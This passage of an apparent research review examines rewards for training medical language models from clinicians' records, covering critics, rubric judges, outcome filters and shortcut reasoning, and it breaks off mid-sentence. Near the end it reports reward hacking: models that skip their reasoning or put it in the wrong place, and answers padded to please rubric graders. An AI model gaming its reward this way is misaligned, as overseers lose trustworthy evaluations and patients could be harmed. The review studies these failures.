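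The log-probability reward avoids this ambiguity because shaping changes Q and V(s) by the same amount, so the advantage doesn't change. But the advantage depends on the experts' circumstances as well as their goals. Suppose they chose CT for the man because an ultrasound in their hospital takes three hours to arrange. In a hospital with an ultrasound machine at the bedside, their aim of a quick and accurate diagnosis would favour ultrasound, but a reward built on their probabilities would still favour CT.

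### Experts who share a mistake

Random errors cause little trouble in this scheme, since different experts make different ones and training averages them out. An error that most experts share is another matter. Let b(s, a) be the amount by which they overrate an action. Their choices then follow

π_E(a | s) ∝ exp((Q(s, a) + b(s, a)) / α)

and the reward contains the bias along with the value. Suppose ultrasound is truly better for the man by 0.3α, but experts overrate CT by 1.0α. They will prefer CT by about two to one. With β = 0.1, the trained model will prefer it by about 1,100 to one. If the reward had contained the true values, the same training would have favoured ultrasound by 20 to one.

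More records would not help, because they would only measure the biased preference more precisely. Adding experts with different biases would help. The formula also gives no sign of the problem, because it treats a mistake shared by two-thirds of experts the same as a sound majority view.

### Why the raw score needs a baseline

The log-probability reward has had a direct test, though on general instructions and not on medicine. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, start from a mathematical result. They prove that supervised fine-tuning is a special case of inverse reinforcement learning. A model that has learned to copy experts token by token therefore contains an implied reward for every token:

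log π(token | text so far) = r + V(next state) − V(current state)

This has the form of a shaped reward, so in theory the log-probability should work as well as r. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned four language models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on 100,000 example answers. They then trained each model further by reinforcement learning, with rewards taken from its own fine-tuned version. They used GPT-4o to compare the answers from before and after this further training on three sets of prompts.

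The raw log-probability made the models worse. They won less than half the time in 11 of the 12 comparisons, with win rates between 40.3% and 50.6%. Li and colleagues attribute this to output length. Logarithms of probabilities are never positive, so an extra token can never raise the total, and a model can raise its score by stopping early.

A clinical version could fail in the same way. If experts would place each order with 50% probability, the log-probabilities of ten orders add up to −6.9, while those of two orders add up to −1.4. A model trained on the total would learn to order less and finish sooner, whatever was wrong with the patient. Standardising the step scores across a group of answers, as *DeepSeekMath* does, should reduce this effect.

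Their remedy was to subtract a baseline, the log-probability under a copy of the model saved halfway through fine-tuning:

r̂(s, a) = log π_final(a | s) − log π_halfway(a | s)

This rewards whatever the model came to favour more during the second half of its training. The win rates rose to between 55.2% and 66.8%. In one example, a pay calculation multiplied by 2.2 instead of 1.2, and the wrong digit received a low reward while most of the surrounding text did not. The gains are fairly convincing for general instruction-following, but other language models wrote most of the example answers, and a language model was also the judge.

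The clinical proposal could use a similar subtraction, since Knecht and colleagues' method produces both a general policy and copies fine-tuned to individual clinicians. The reward would be

r̂(s, a) = log π_best(a | s) − log π_general(a | s)

Suppose clinicians in general choose CT for the man 60% of the time, ultrasound 30% and no imaging 10%, while the best clinicians choose them 55%, 40% and 5% of the time. The log-probability under the best clinicians' policy still ranks CT first. Subtracting the log-probability under the general policy ranks ultrasound first, at +0.29, followed by CT at −0.09 and no imaging at −0.69. Customs that all the doctors share, such as the early-morning blood draw, would largely cancel out. However, this difference would reward a personal quirk of the best doctors as much as whatever makes them good, and estimates of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities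 would be poor for rare actions.

Li and colleagues also prove that such a reward is safe to optimise if it is accurate enough. For text of H tokens,

true gain ≥ measured gain − 2H × (largest error in the reward)

Over 100 steps with errors of up to 0.05, the measured gain must exceed 10 before this guarantees any improvement. The "true" reward is the one that explains the experts' behaviour, so if the experts share a mistake, the guaranteed improvement is in a reward that includes that mistake.

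### Training a critic to recognise expert work

Another way to get a reward from demonstrations is to train a *critic*, a model that sees a piece of work and estimates the probability D that an expert produced it. If half the examples come from experts and half from the model in training, the best possible critic has

D = π_E / (π_E + π), so log(D / (1 − D)) = log π_E − log π

The second expression is usually used as the reward. Unlike the plain log-probability, it falls when the model overuses an action. If the model ordered CT for 90% of patients like the man, ultrasound for 8% and no imaging for 2%, the rewards would be −0.41, +1.32 and +1.61, and training would push it back towards the experts' mix. Once the model matched the experts, every action would earn a reward of zero, so a critic of this kind would preserve the minority choices.

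A critic can often recognise experts by signs unrelated to quality, such as their phrasing. In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) address this with a method called R-AIRL, which changes the two groups that the critic learns to separate. The good group contains the expert's reasoning and any model reasoning that reached the expert's answer. The bad group contains model reasoning that reached a different answer and expert reasoning with inserted errors. Both groups now include expert-style and model-style writing, so the critic cannot reliably separate them by style alone.

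In a test on school mathematics problems, a 3-billion-parameter model solved 31% with a critic trained only to separate expert from model. Sorting by answer raised this to 56%. Inserting errors added little accuracy but made the critic better at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

R-AIRL is also the only method here with results on medical questions. Its dataset, MedReason, draws on American medical licensing questions and Indian medical entrance examinations, with about 7,000 questions for training and 1,000 for testing. ChatGPT wrote the "expert" reasoning, which was then filtered for quality. The table gives the percentage of test questions each model answered correctly. The middle column shows the version of R-AIRL that applies its reward at the end of the answer, and the last column shows training with access to the answer key.

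| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | R-AIRL | Reward from answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4 | 67.1 | 69.2 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 79.5 | 77.6 | 82.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 67.4 | 68.9 | 71.8 |

Each figure has a margin of error of roughly 2 to 2.5 points, so these results do not show that R-AIRL beats plain imitation on medical questions. The learned reward was more useful for choosing among finished answers. When Fanconi and colleagues sampled 16 answers per question and kept the one with the highest reward, accuracy on MedReason rose by 0.1 to 5.8 points in all nine configurations they tried.

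They also varied how often the critic scored the text: once at the end, every 15 tokens, or at every token. Scoring once at the end produced the best model in seven of nine cases across the three datasets. On school mathematics, one model's accuracy was 38.4% with scores at every token and 85.8% with one score at the end. They attribute this to the critic's errors in scoring individual tokens, which add noise to the reward. This is evidence against premise 4, which relies on frequent scores, but the test is imperfect because their training averaged the token scores over each answer and gave every token the same credit. Token-level scores did help to find errors. In mathematics solutions with one planted mistake, the sharpest drop in the reward fell within seven tokens of the mistake in 55% to 81% of cases, depending on the model.

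The sorting step would be hard to apply to hospital records. An examination question has a right answer, and the expert's reasoning reaches it. For a recorded visit, the nearest equivalent is the doctor's own diagnosis or order, so the critic would learn to treat agreement with the doctor as good reasoning even when the doctor was wrong.

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) trains the critic alongside the policy and lets the critic reason before it decides. A single language model serves as both. As the critic, it sees one answer by an expert and one by the policy, and either picks the one it thinks is the expert's or declares a tie. As the policy, it earns a reward when the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's, and a smaller one for a tie. The critic judges answers in pairs because if it saw them one at a time, it would have to guess once the policy became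 good, and the rewards would become random.

The method, called RARO, performed nearly as well as training with an automatic checker on a simple number puzzle, and it did well on harder tasks. The puzzle results come from a 1.5-billion-parameter model and the others from a 7-billion-parameter one.

| Task | Supervised fine-tuning | RARO | Automatic checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number puzzle, correct | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
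| Advanced mathematics, correct | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poems preferred to the expert's | 5.9% | 25.0% | none exists |

The poetry result is the most relevant to medicine because poems have no answer key. But GPT-5 judged the poems, and it could not determine whether a treatment worked. The method also depends on getting many parts right. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, removing the store of past answers used to train the critic reduced accuracy on advanced mathematics from 41.3% to 35.4%, about the same as supervised fine-tuning (35.7%).

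RARO scores only the final answer, so it would supply an outcome reward rather than the process reward the clinical proposal requires. It also still targets the experts' behaviour, because Cai and colleagues derive the method from the goal of making the experts' answers as probable as possible. The critic is rewarded for identifying the expert's answer, whether or not that answer is right.

### Scoring written reasoning with a policy over orders

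All the formulas above require the probability of what the model proposed. The LCBM has probabilities only for its order codes, so it cannot score free text until the text is mapped to those codes. For example, "The pain comes in waves, so a stone is likely" contains no order, and "I would image the kidneys" contains an order without specifying its code.

One approach is to skip the policy and compare the text directly with what the expert did. Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, break each expert solution into steps, give the model the problem and the expert's earlier steps, and ask for the next one. The model first writes private reasoning and then commits to a step. The reward is the textual overlap between its step and the expert's:

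R = 2M / T

Here M is the amount of matching text and T is the combined length of both steps. An answer in the wrong format scores −1. The private reasoning does not affect the score, so the model can reach the expert's step in its own way.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,000 hard mathematics questions, using DeepSeek-R1's solutions as the expert demonstrations. Training the model to imitate the solutions directly made it worse. Training it with the overlap reward improved it substantially, and following that with training on correct final answers worked best. The overlap reward gives useful feedback even when the model never reaches a correct answer, which would also help in medicine.

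Textual overlap is a poor measure of clinical agreement. A character-by-character comparison gives "CT abdomen with contrast" and "CT abdomen without contrast" a similarity of 0.94, although they are different examinations and the choice between them can matter. The score falls to 0.30 for "CT abdomen with contrast" and "contrast-enhanced abdominal CT", which are the same examination. Deng and colleagues say that other similarity measures could replace theirs, and a clinical version would need one.

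Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LeAct*, worked on a problem closer to the clinical one: their experts were mostly programs that choose moves in games such as poker and never explain them. The method works backwards from the expert's choice. The language model receives a game position and a loose description of the expert's policy, such as "mostly fold with occasional calls", and writes eight possible explanations. Each explanation z then gets a score for how much it helps the model to predict the expert's action y in position x:

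Δ = log p(y | x, z) − log p(y | x)

The method keeps up to two explanations with the highest positive scores, trains the model on them, and repeats the process. In the larger games, the resulting models came five times closer to the expert's policy than the strongest competing method. Choosing the explanations at random removed the advantage.

Two features of this design would suit clinical data. The score uses the probability of the action, so the wording of an explanation doesn't have to be graded. The model also learns to state the expert's full set of probabilities, which would preserve a 60/30/10 split instead of sharpening it. But Yang and colleagues chose experts that play almost perfectly. With doctors' records, the same procedure would reward a convincing explanation equally whether the order was good or bad.

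For the clinical proposal, it would probably be most practical for the reasoning model to end each step by choosing a code from the hospital's list. The LCBM could then score that code. A second language model could instead translate free text into codes, but its mistakes would introduce errors into the reward, and the reasoning model might learn to use wordings that are mistranslated into codes that score higher.

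Some actions are hard to score even as a list of codes. The LCBM predicts simultaneous orders one at a time, so the probability of a set of three is a sum over the six sequences in which the model could have listed them, and it shrinks with every order added. Doing nothing is even harder to score. The LCBM has no direct way to score a decision to wait, because it learns only from orders that doctors placed. The 10% of experts who chose no imaging for the man would appear in its training data only through whatever they ordered next.

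Both arrangements reward the model's order, not the reasoning it wrote beforehand. A model that ordered CT because the pain came in waves would get the same reward as one that ordered CT because the patient's name began with K. The reward is a process reward only in that it scores each action along the way, which is a weaker claim than premise 4.

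## Medical models rewarded for matching recorded care

Nobody has published a test of premise 4 in the form Knecht and colleagues proposed, which uses the best clinicians' policy as the reward. Several teams have trained medical language models to match recorded care, but their rewards don't distinguish good clinicians from bad ones, so this work tests only whether agreement with a record is a useful training signal.

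The simplest of these rewards compare lists. *MediRec* (2025) trains a model to recommend medicines for Chinese patients, using GRPO and a reward for overlap with what the doctor prescribed. One of its two measures of overlap is the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × matches ÷ (items proposed + items recorded)

If the doctor prescribed four drugs and the model proposes five, three of which match, F1 is 6 ÷ 9, or 0.67. The other measure, Jaccard similarity, divides the matches by the number of different drugs across both lists, which gives 3 ÷ 6, or 0.5. *Lingdan-V2* (2026) applies F1 to herbal prescriptions in traditional Chinese medicine and gives it nine times the weight of correct formatting.

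Neither reward depends on whether the patient got better. If the doctor prescribed an unnecessary drug, the model loses points for leaving it out. *GRAIN* (2026), which recommends medicines from MIMIC-IV records, acknowledges in its ethics statement that agreement with past prescriptions is only a proxy and may carry over prescribing biases.

*MedAction* (2026) comes closer to a process reward. It trained a 27-billion-parameter model to order tests over several turns and revise its leading diagnosis as results arrived. Training rewarded both the correct diagnosis and the choice of tests. One version of the test reward gave credit for Jaccard overlap with the tests documented in the case. A stricter version credited a documented test only if the model's next revision did not move its leading diagnosis further from the correct one. Under the overlap reward, 15.2% of tests led to a revision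 in the wrong direction, compared with 4.6% under the stricter reward. Some of this improvement is to be expected, since the stricter reward directly targets such revisions. Still, the result suggests that rewarding a model for ordering the documented tests does not ensure that it interprets them correctly. The stricter reward also requires a known diagnosis, which an ordinary hospital record may not supply.

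### A rubric written from what happened next

List overlap doesn't work for open-ended questions, such as how to manage a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *CLR-voyance* (Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues, 2026) tried to build a reward for these questions from MIMIC-IV. The method cuts each hospital admission into a past, which the model is given during training, and a future, which is withheld. The cut is placed at random, but about two-thirds of cuts fall in the middle third of the recorded events and fewer than 1% in the first tenth. The training therefore includes few of the early decisions for which a process reward would be most useful.

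A second language model, Qwen3-32B, sees both halves. It writes a question that a reader could answer from the past alone, and a reference answer that at least one future event supports. The questions cover diagnosis, treatment, procedures and how to respond to uncertainty. Qwen3-32B then writes a rubric for that patient, a list of pass-or-fail criteria worth between −10 and +10 points each. Finally, it grades the trained model's answer:

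score = points for all criteria met ÷ total of the positive points

The score ranges from 0 to 1. GRPO adds two rewards for correct formatting, each worth up to 1, and uses the total to compare four or eight answers to the same question. Each answer gets one score for everything in it, so this is an outcome reward, not a process reward.

If the record for the woman with the inflamed gallbladder were cut at 15:30, the ultrasound, the antibiotic and the move to a ward would all come after the cut. The question might be which investigation should come next. The table shows an invented rubric and two answers, one proposing the ultrasound that her doctor ordered and the other proposing a CT scan.

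| Criterion | Points | Ultrasound answer | CT answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends a gallbladder ultrasound | +10 | Met | Not met |
| Cites the high white-cell count | +8 | Met | Met |
| Names two other possible diagnoses | +7 | Met | Met |
| Explains the plan clearly | +5 | Met | Met |
| Recommends discharge without tests | −8 | Not met | Not met |
| **Score** | | **1.00** | **0.67** |

The scores differ only in the part that rewards agreement with the doctor. The rest rewards thoroughness and good presentation, which the CT answer also has. An answer recommending ultrasound, CT and MRI together would also score 1.00.

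The real rubrics vary in how closely they follow the record. In one published example, the reference answer for a heart patient was what the team had ordered, an electrocardiogram and a blood test for heart damage. The supporting evidence was that the patient had that blood test the next morning. In another example, about a patient under observation in the emergency department, the rubric gave 20 of its 62 points for clear communication and 7 for accuracy. The accuracy criterion required only that the answer recognise the need for diagnostic tests.

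The rubrics also contain mistakes. One for a maternity patient subtracted points for mentioning appropriate doses, which a doctor would want. The model lost 5 of 70 points on that case, for a score of 0.929.

### How much the training helped

Nagar and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small general-purpose reasoning model, and tested it on 7,927 admissions kept out of the training data. The table gives the average rubric scores.

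| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| CLR-voyance-8B (GRPO, then weight merging) | 84.91% |
| Qwen3-8B after GRPO | 77.95% |
| GPT-5 | 77.83% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.74% |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 75.28% |
| MedGemma-27B | 66.66% |
| Qwen3-8B after supervised fine-tuning | 52.36% |

GRPO itself added only 2.67 points. The other 6.96 came from weight merging, in which the researchers calculated how GRPO had changed each of the model's weights, kept mainly the largest changes and added them back to the original model. They suggest that merging restored some of the original model's vocabulary, such as the names of drugs and body parts. This can't be the whole explanation, because the merged model scored more than 11 points higher on accuracy than either the original or the GRPO version. The changes added in merging came from training with the reward, but only the 2.67-point gain is direct evidence that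 the reward improved the answers.

The test used new admissions, so the model could not have done well simply by memorising the training cases. But the test used the same kind of rubric as the training, with the same scoring rule and judge, so the model may have learned what Qwen3-32B tends to put in a rubric, an advantage that GPT-5 did not have.

CLR-voyance-8B probably outscored GPT-5 partly because its answers were longer, averaging about 8,300 characters against 3,000. Its largest lead was on completeness (80.93% against 59.57%). It led by 11 points on accuracy, and GPT-5 was slightly ahead on communication. A longer answer has more chances to meet a positive criterion, and the rubrics rarely penalised excess. In the sample that doctors later reviewed, only 71 of roughly 2,500 criteria carried negative points, and the doctors considered 27 of those relevant.

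The poor result for supervised fine-tuning has a similar explanation. This version learned to imitate reference answers written by Qwen3-32B, which typically named a single action. Its completeness score dropped from 58.72% to 17.83%, and it sometimes gave no final answer. Because the rubric rewards long answers, the drop is weak evidence that imitation teaches worse clinical decisions. For a weaker starting model, MedGemma-4B, the same fine-tuning raised the score from 27.01% to 52.89%, though GRPO raised it further, to 63.40%.

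Improvements were smaller with other scoring methods. CLR-voyance-8B beat its starting model by 1 to 5 points on four medical benchmarks, but each had only 200 questions, so some of these gains could be due to chance. On HealthBench, a set of health conversations also scored with rubrics, its score rose from 0.364 to 0.415. The MedGemma-4B version lost 10 points on DDXPlus, a diagnosis test, although the paper's text reports an improvement on every benchmark.

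### What doctors made of the answers

Four doctors compared pairs of answers without knowing which model had written each one. Two orthopaedic surgeons judged the spine cases, and two family doctors judged the obesity cases. The table shows how often they preferred CLR-voyance-8B.

| Compared with | Surgeons | Family doctors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.6% | 48.0% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-7B | 94.2% | 82.2% |
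| Qwen3-8B before training | 89.5% | 62.7% |

The surgeons' preference is hard to separate from a preference for length. When the two agreed on a winner, they chose the longer answer 98.7% of the time. They took a median of 13 and 18 seconds to decide each case, but an 8,300-character answer takes several minutes to read.

The doctors' comments help explain the split. One surgeon wanted the model to cover everything because "missing something is medical negligence" and could lead to charges. A family doctor objected that sending patients for as many tests as possible wastes limited resources. Fear of being sued can distort recorded orders, and here it also affected one doctor's evaluation of the model.

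The paper gives conflicting accounts of what the doctors could see. In one, they saw only the past and the two answers. In the other, the screen also showed the future events and the reference answer, which would have let them favour whichever answer agreed with the record.

Nagar and colleagues also asked Qwen3-32B to choose between the same pairs of answers. In the spine cases where both surgeons preferred CLR-voyance-8B's answer to GPT-5's, Qwen3-32B chose GPT-5's about nine times out of ten. It was also the judge on the main test, so CLR-voyance-8B's lead there may depend on breaking the judgement into rubric criteria.

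The doctors also reviewed the rubrics and used them to grade CLR-voyance-8B's answers. They considered 89.1% of the criteria relevant, and their verdicts matched Qwen3-32B's 76.7% of the time. One family doctor noted in 14 cases that the model had described a 45-year-old man having a heart attack when the patient was a woman in her seventies. Nagar and colleagues suspect that the starting model had memorised the man's case. Training on the rubric reward did not remove the error, which could be dangerous if it led to treatment for a heart attack.

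A public hospital network has used CLR-voyance-8B for more than six months to draft the parts of patient notes that need reasoning, such as assessments and plans. Doctors can edit each draft before saving it. An earlier model, trained on the hospital's own notes, had copied their style well but struggled with these sections. CLR-voyance-8B has processed more than 1.03 trillion tokens and helps draft thousands of notes a day. The system is therefore practical enough for daily use, but Nagar and colleagues do not report how often doctors correct the drafts or whether patients do better.

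### Choosing cases that ended well

Nagar and colleagues excluded any admission followed by another admission or by death within two years, so that the future would show good care rather than "a record of downstream harm". They describe the remaining cases as successful patient journeys and the reward as "anchored in true causal outcomes".

The effect of such a filter follows from the rules of probability. If π(a | s) is the clinicians' policy, the frequency of action a among the cases that ended well is

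π_kept(a | s) = π(a | s) × P(good outcome | s, a) ÷ P(good outcome | s)

The filter makes an action more common in the data if patients who received it did better than average, whether or not the action was the reason.

The earlier antibiotic example shows what can go wrong. The drug helped patients whether or not they looked gravely ill, but doctors gave it mostly to those who did. Removing everyone who died changes as follows the share of patients who received the drug:

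| Patients | Before the filter | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Gravely ill | 80% | 82% |
| Not gravely ill | 20% | 20.2% |
| Both groups together | 50% | 47.7% |

If the record shows which patients looked gravely ill, the filter pushes the policy in the right direction, but only slightly, because most patients survive whatever the doctor chooses. If the record doesn't show this, a model can learn only from the combined row, and the filter makes a treatment that saves lives less common in the demonstrations.

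The filter has a much stronger effect on which patients remain. People who stay out of hospital for two years were mostly healthier to begin with, so the filter removes many patients with cancer, heart failure or other long-term illnesses, however well their doctors treated them. A return to hospital may also be part of good care. *Reinforcement Learning over Patient Trajectories for Clinical Reasoning in EHR Foundation Models* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a patient with repeated hospital stays for chemotherapy who came back within 30 days for more treatment. The two-year rule would treat the earlier stays as failures.

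It would also count some failures as successes, because the rule in CLR-voyance treats a record that stops the same as a recovery. MIMIC-IV covers one hospital and records deaths for only a year after discharge, so a patient who went to a different hospital a month later, or died at home after 18 months, could pass the filter. Xiao and colleagues faced the same gap when they used MIMIC-IV to predict returns to intensive care within two years. They dropped 58% of the intensive-care stays because the patient's record ended too early to show what had happened.

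A good outcome is also weak evidence that any single decision was right. If the woman with the inflamed gallbladder recovers and stays well, her whole admission qualifies, including the ultrasound, the routine morning blood tests and any unnecessary scan. Qwen3-32B could base a reference answer on any of them.

The phrase "true causal outcomes" is therefore an overstatement. A causal claim requires a comparison with what would have happened under a different action, but every action in the filtered data appears to succeed 100% of the time. In the published examples, most of the future events that support the reference answers are the team's next actions, such as prescribing a drug or ordering a test, rather than effects on the patient. The phrase is more accurate for some diagnosis questions, where a later scan or culture can reveal what was already wrong. But CLR-voyance-8B's lead over GPT-5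 was smallest on diagnosis (2.7 points) and largest on procedures (8.0 points), where the correct answer depends most on what the team chose to do.

Knecht and colleagues plan to avoid this kind of selection by choosing clinicians for their causal effect on outcomes. CLR-voyance selects by the raw outcome alone, so its results do not test that plan.

### Predicting actions and predicting outcomes

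Other projects reward a model for predicting what will happen to the patient. Liao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *EHR-R1*, used both types of reward in one system. They took 42 tasks from MIMIC-IV. In 24 of them, the model predicts what the record will show next, such as a test, treatment, diagnosis or transfer, and earns the F1 score of its list. In the other 18, it predicts whether an event such as death or readmission will happen within a set time, and earns a point for the right answer. (One formula in the paper swaps the two rewards, apparently by mistake.)

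Supervised training came first, on 3.5 million examples without reasoning and 300,000 with reasoning written by GPT-4o. Reinforcement learning followed, with only 500 examples per task. The table compares the largest version (72 billion parameters) with the best competing model on each type of task. AUROC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a patient who had the event than to one who did not, so guessing scores 0.5. The last two rows come from a separate test on patients with appendicitis, cholecystitis, diverticulitis or pancreatitis.

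| Task | Measure | EHR-R1 | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next recorded decision | F1 | 0.674 | 0.354 |
| Risk of an event | AUROC | 0.952 | 0.825 |
| Main disease | F1 | 0.891 | 0.884 |
| Full set of diagnosis codes | F1 | 0.350 | 0.286 |

EHR-R1 far outperforms its competitors at predicting the hospital's next entry but barely beats them at naming the patient's disease. The disease task is easier, which leaves less room for a lead. However, the pattern also suggests that much of EHR-R1's advantage comes from knowing how this hospital works and records its care. The competitors weren't trained on these records, although they could choose from a list that included the right answers.

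The published comparisons don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. For the smallest version, supervised training on examples without reasoning raised the average F1 on next decisions from 0.162 to 0.506. Reasoning examples, reinforcement learning and written reasoning at test time together raised it to 0.544. Reinforcement learning can therefore explain at most a small part of the total gain.

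Fang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Better EHR Reasoning in LLMs*, added a reward for the reasons behind a prediction. Their method, EAG-RL, trains a language model to predict death in hospital or readmission within 30 days and to list the features of the record that mattered most. The reward is

R = λ × outcome score + (1 − λ) × overlap of features

The outcome score is higher when the model puts more probability on what actually happened. The overlap is the Jaccard similarity between the features the model lists and those an "expert" attends to. The expert is ConCare, a small neural network trained to predict outcomes from health records, not a clinician. If the language model lists white-cell count, creatinine and bilirubin, and ConCare attends to white-cell count, creatinine and lactate, they share two of four distinct features, so the overlap is 0.5.

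Fang and colleagues report an average improvement of 14.62% across two hospital datasets. This result is encouraging for rewards that score part of the reasoning as well as the answer. But ConCare selects features that help predict an outcome, and these may not be the features that should guide treatment. Old age, for example, is a good predictor of death but can't be treated.

Xiao and colleagues left clinicians' actions out of the reward. They trained ETHOS, a model with 9 million parameters that generates a patient's possible future one recorded event at a time. To estimate the risk of readmission, it generates 20 futures and counts how many include a readmission. In training, a generated future earned 1 point if it was right about whether the real patient was readmitted within 30 days, and 0 otherwise. Futures that ended too soon to tell had no effect on training.

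| Training of the 9-million-parameter model | AUROC for 30-day readmission |
|---|---|
| Prediction of the next event only | 0.7385 |
| Further imitation of the recorded futures | 0.6610 |
| Reinforcement learning with GRPO | 0.7455 |
| Reinforcement learning with DAPO, a variant of GRPO | 0.7515 |

The improvement from reinforcement learning is small, but it carried over to other tasks. GRPO training rewarded the model only on readmission, yet it also raised the AUROC for death in hospital from 0.8605 to 0.8723 and made the generated futures more like the real ones. Direct imitation of recorded futures made the predictions worse. Unlike the imitation failure in CLR-voyance, this one can't be due to a rubric that favours long answers. However, ETHOS writes event codes rather than explanations, so the result may not apply to reasoning models.

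Rewarding accurate prediction tracks what happens to patients better than rewarding agreement with their doctors, but it doesn't reward helping them. ETHOS earns the same point for correctly predicting a readmission as for correctly predicting that the patient will stay well. It learns what usually follows the care doctors give, and using it to choose treatments could do harm. If the record in the antibiotic example did not show which patients looked gravely ill, an accurate model would forecast more deaths with the drug than without it, and a hospital that chose the option with the better forecast would withhold the drug.

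## Whether matching actions teaches the reasons behind them

According to premise 5, a model rewarded only for placing the same orders as experts would still learn the logic behind those orders. Testing that claim requires a definition of clinical logic that a model could fail to meet.

Clinical logic links findings and actions to their expected effects, so for a choice between actions a and b it determines the expected gain from choosing a:

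G(s) = E[Y_a − Y_b | s]

Here a higher Y means a better outcome. A model has the clinical logic of this choice if it prefers a when G is positive and b when G is negative, even for patients unlike those in its training records.

The definition leads to two tests. The model's order should change if someone edits the case so that a different action becomes the better one, and it should stay the same if the edited detail has no bearing on the effects. For the woman with the inflamed gallbladder, moving the pain to the lower right of her abdomen would suggest appendicitis and might favour a different scan, but changing her surname should make no difference.

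Three other properties are easy to mistake for clinical logic:

| Property | What it requires | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate prediction | The model's orders match the doctors' orders | Compare them on new records |
| Plausible rationale | The written reasons convince a clinician | Ask clinicians to read them |
| Faithful reasoning | The written reasons helped to produce the order | Alter the reasons and see whether the order changes |
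| Clinical logic | The order follows from what the action does for the patient | Alter the findings and see whether the order changes when it should |

A model can explain its actions faithfully even when its clinical logic is bad. If a model ordered an ultrasound because it was afternoon and the hospital scans everyone in the afternoon, saying so would be faithful, but that is a terrible medical reason for a scan. A model could also pass both tests for clinical logic without writing any explanation.

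### Two models that place identical orders

A hypothetical hospital sees 100 patients a day. Thirty have chest pain, and they all arrive between 14:00 and 17:00 because a local clinic sends them then. The other 70 come at other times. Doctors order a blood test for heart damage only for the patients with chest pain.

Two models can match the doctors' test orders for every patient in the records while following different rules. One might order the test when the patient has chest pain, and the other when the patient arrives between 14:00 and 17:00. Any reward based on those orders gives both models the same score. If a model in training used the first rule in half of its sampled answers and the second in the other half, all the answers would earn the same reward, so GRPO would reinforce neither rule.

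Then the clinic starts sending its patients in the morning, and 20 people with sprained ankles come in the afternoon instead. The first model carries on as before, but the second tests all 20 patients with sprains and none of the 30 with chest pain.

Editing the records during training would not reliably solve the problem. If someone changed the arrival time in a chart, the reward would then come from the LCBM's prediction for the edited chart, and an LCBM trained at this hospital could also have learned either rule.

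In real records, a few patients with chest pain would arrive at night, and the reward would favour the first model on those cases. But if the two rules disagreed for one patient in a hundred, the second model would lose very little reward by relying on the hour. Records from many hospitals would help more, because schedules differ. Knit Health's newer model draws on 30 health systems, which should remove many local coincidences but not those caused by habits that most hospitals share, such as the early-morning blood draw.

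There is a reasonable case for optimism, because a language model has already been trained on medical text that links chest pain to heart attacks and therefore starts out closer to the first rule than to the second. But this head start is weakest for knowledge that no textbook records, which is what the proposal is meant to add.

### Right answers with the wrong reasons

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, analyse this problem for models trained only on whether their final answer is correct. They split the output into a rationale r and an answer a, so that for a question x

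π(r, a | x) = π(r | x) × π(a | x, r)

A correct answer earns one point, and the training update applies that point to both the rationale and the answer. A *spurious shortcut* is a rationale that isn't enough to establish the answer, but the model still answers correctly because of associations it had already learned. Under the theorem, training makes such a rationale more likely whenever a correct answer follows it, because the update is the same whether or not the rationale led to the answer.

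The theorem does not compare shortcuts with sound reasoning. If sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often, GRPO will tend to reinforce it more, and the shortcut may disappear. In the chest-pain hospital, the shortcut always works, so nothing would displace it. The same argument applies to a reward for matching orders. Scoring each order separately gives more detailed feedback, but the reasoning before each order still receives that order's score, whatever that reasoning contains.

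CARE's remedy is to filter the answers it rewards. The model writes eight answers to each question, and an answer earns a point only if it is correct, its text is neither unusually predictable nor unusually improbable for the model, and its rationale is *sufficient*. A rationale is sufficient if the model reproduces its original answer when the researchers give it the rationale without the question.

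The filter can remove rationales that point to a different answer or to none, but it doesn't check whether a rationale is true or whether the model used it. "The diagnosis is cholecystitis" would pass, since anyone could recover the answer from it. "Gallstones are common at her age", the lucky guess in the earlier GRPO example, might pass too. Early in training, 48.5% of correct answers failed the check, and the share later fell to 15%. Better reasoning could explain that fall, but so could rationales that made the answer more obvious.

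Accuracy improved only slightly. Across three medical benchmarks, the starting model averaged 63.9%, ordinary GRPO 64.3% and CARE 65.4%. Without the sufficiency check, CARE scored 64.6%.

The effect on the written reasoning was much larger. Three experts reviewed rationales for 500 exam questions that both trained models had answered correctly. They judged that 45.0% of ordinary GRPO's rationales relied on shortcuts, while 86.2% of CARE's contained valid reasoning. This is good evidence that ordinary outcome rewards leave a lot of bad reasoning uncorrected. However, the experts judged only the text, so their verdicts show that CARE's rationales were more plausible but don't establish that they more faithfully reflected how the model reached its answers.

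Another experiment comes closer to testing clinical logic. Zhou and colleagues added irrelevant symptoms and other noise to the questions. Performance fell by 13.3% for the starting model, 15.3% after ordinary GRPO and 3.8% for CARE, so ordinary reinforcement learning made the model slightly more sensitive to noise, while the filter made it much less so. The experiment covers only half of the definition, though. A model that gave too little weight to new information would also do well on it. A full test would also add symptoms that ought to change the answer.

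### Models that skip or misplace their reasoning

Sometimes a model stops reasoning almost entirely. *Med-RLVR* (2025) follows a 3-billion-parameter model through training on medical multiple-choice questions. At one stage, the model gave the answer at the start of its reasoning section and wrote much less. Later, it put step-by-step reasoning before the section meant for it. It eventually went back to reasoning in the right place, but still gamed the reward on some questions.

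Tarek and Beheshti (2025) give an example of the first behaviour in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*. Asked how to treat a man with itchy, watery eyes, a model wrote only one sentence in its reasoning section, stating that ketotifen eye drops were the most appropriate treatment. It then selected that option and earned full reward without giving any reasoning for the choice.

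They tried to stop both behaviours with penalties:

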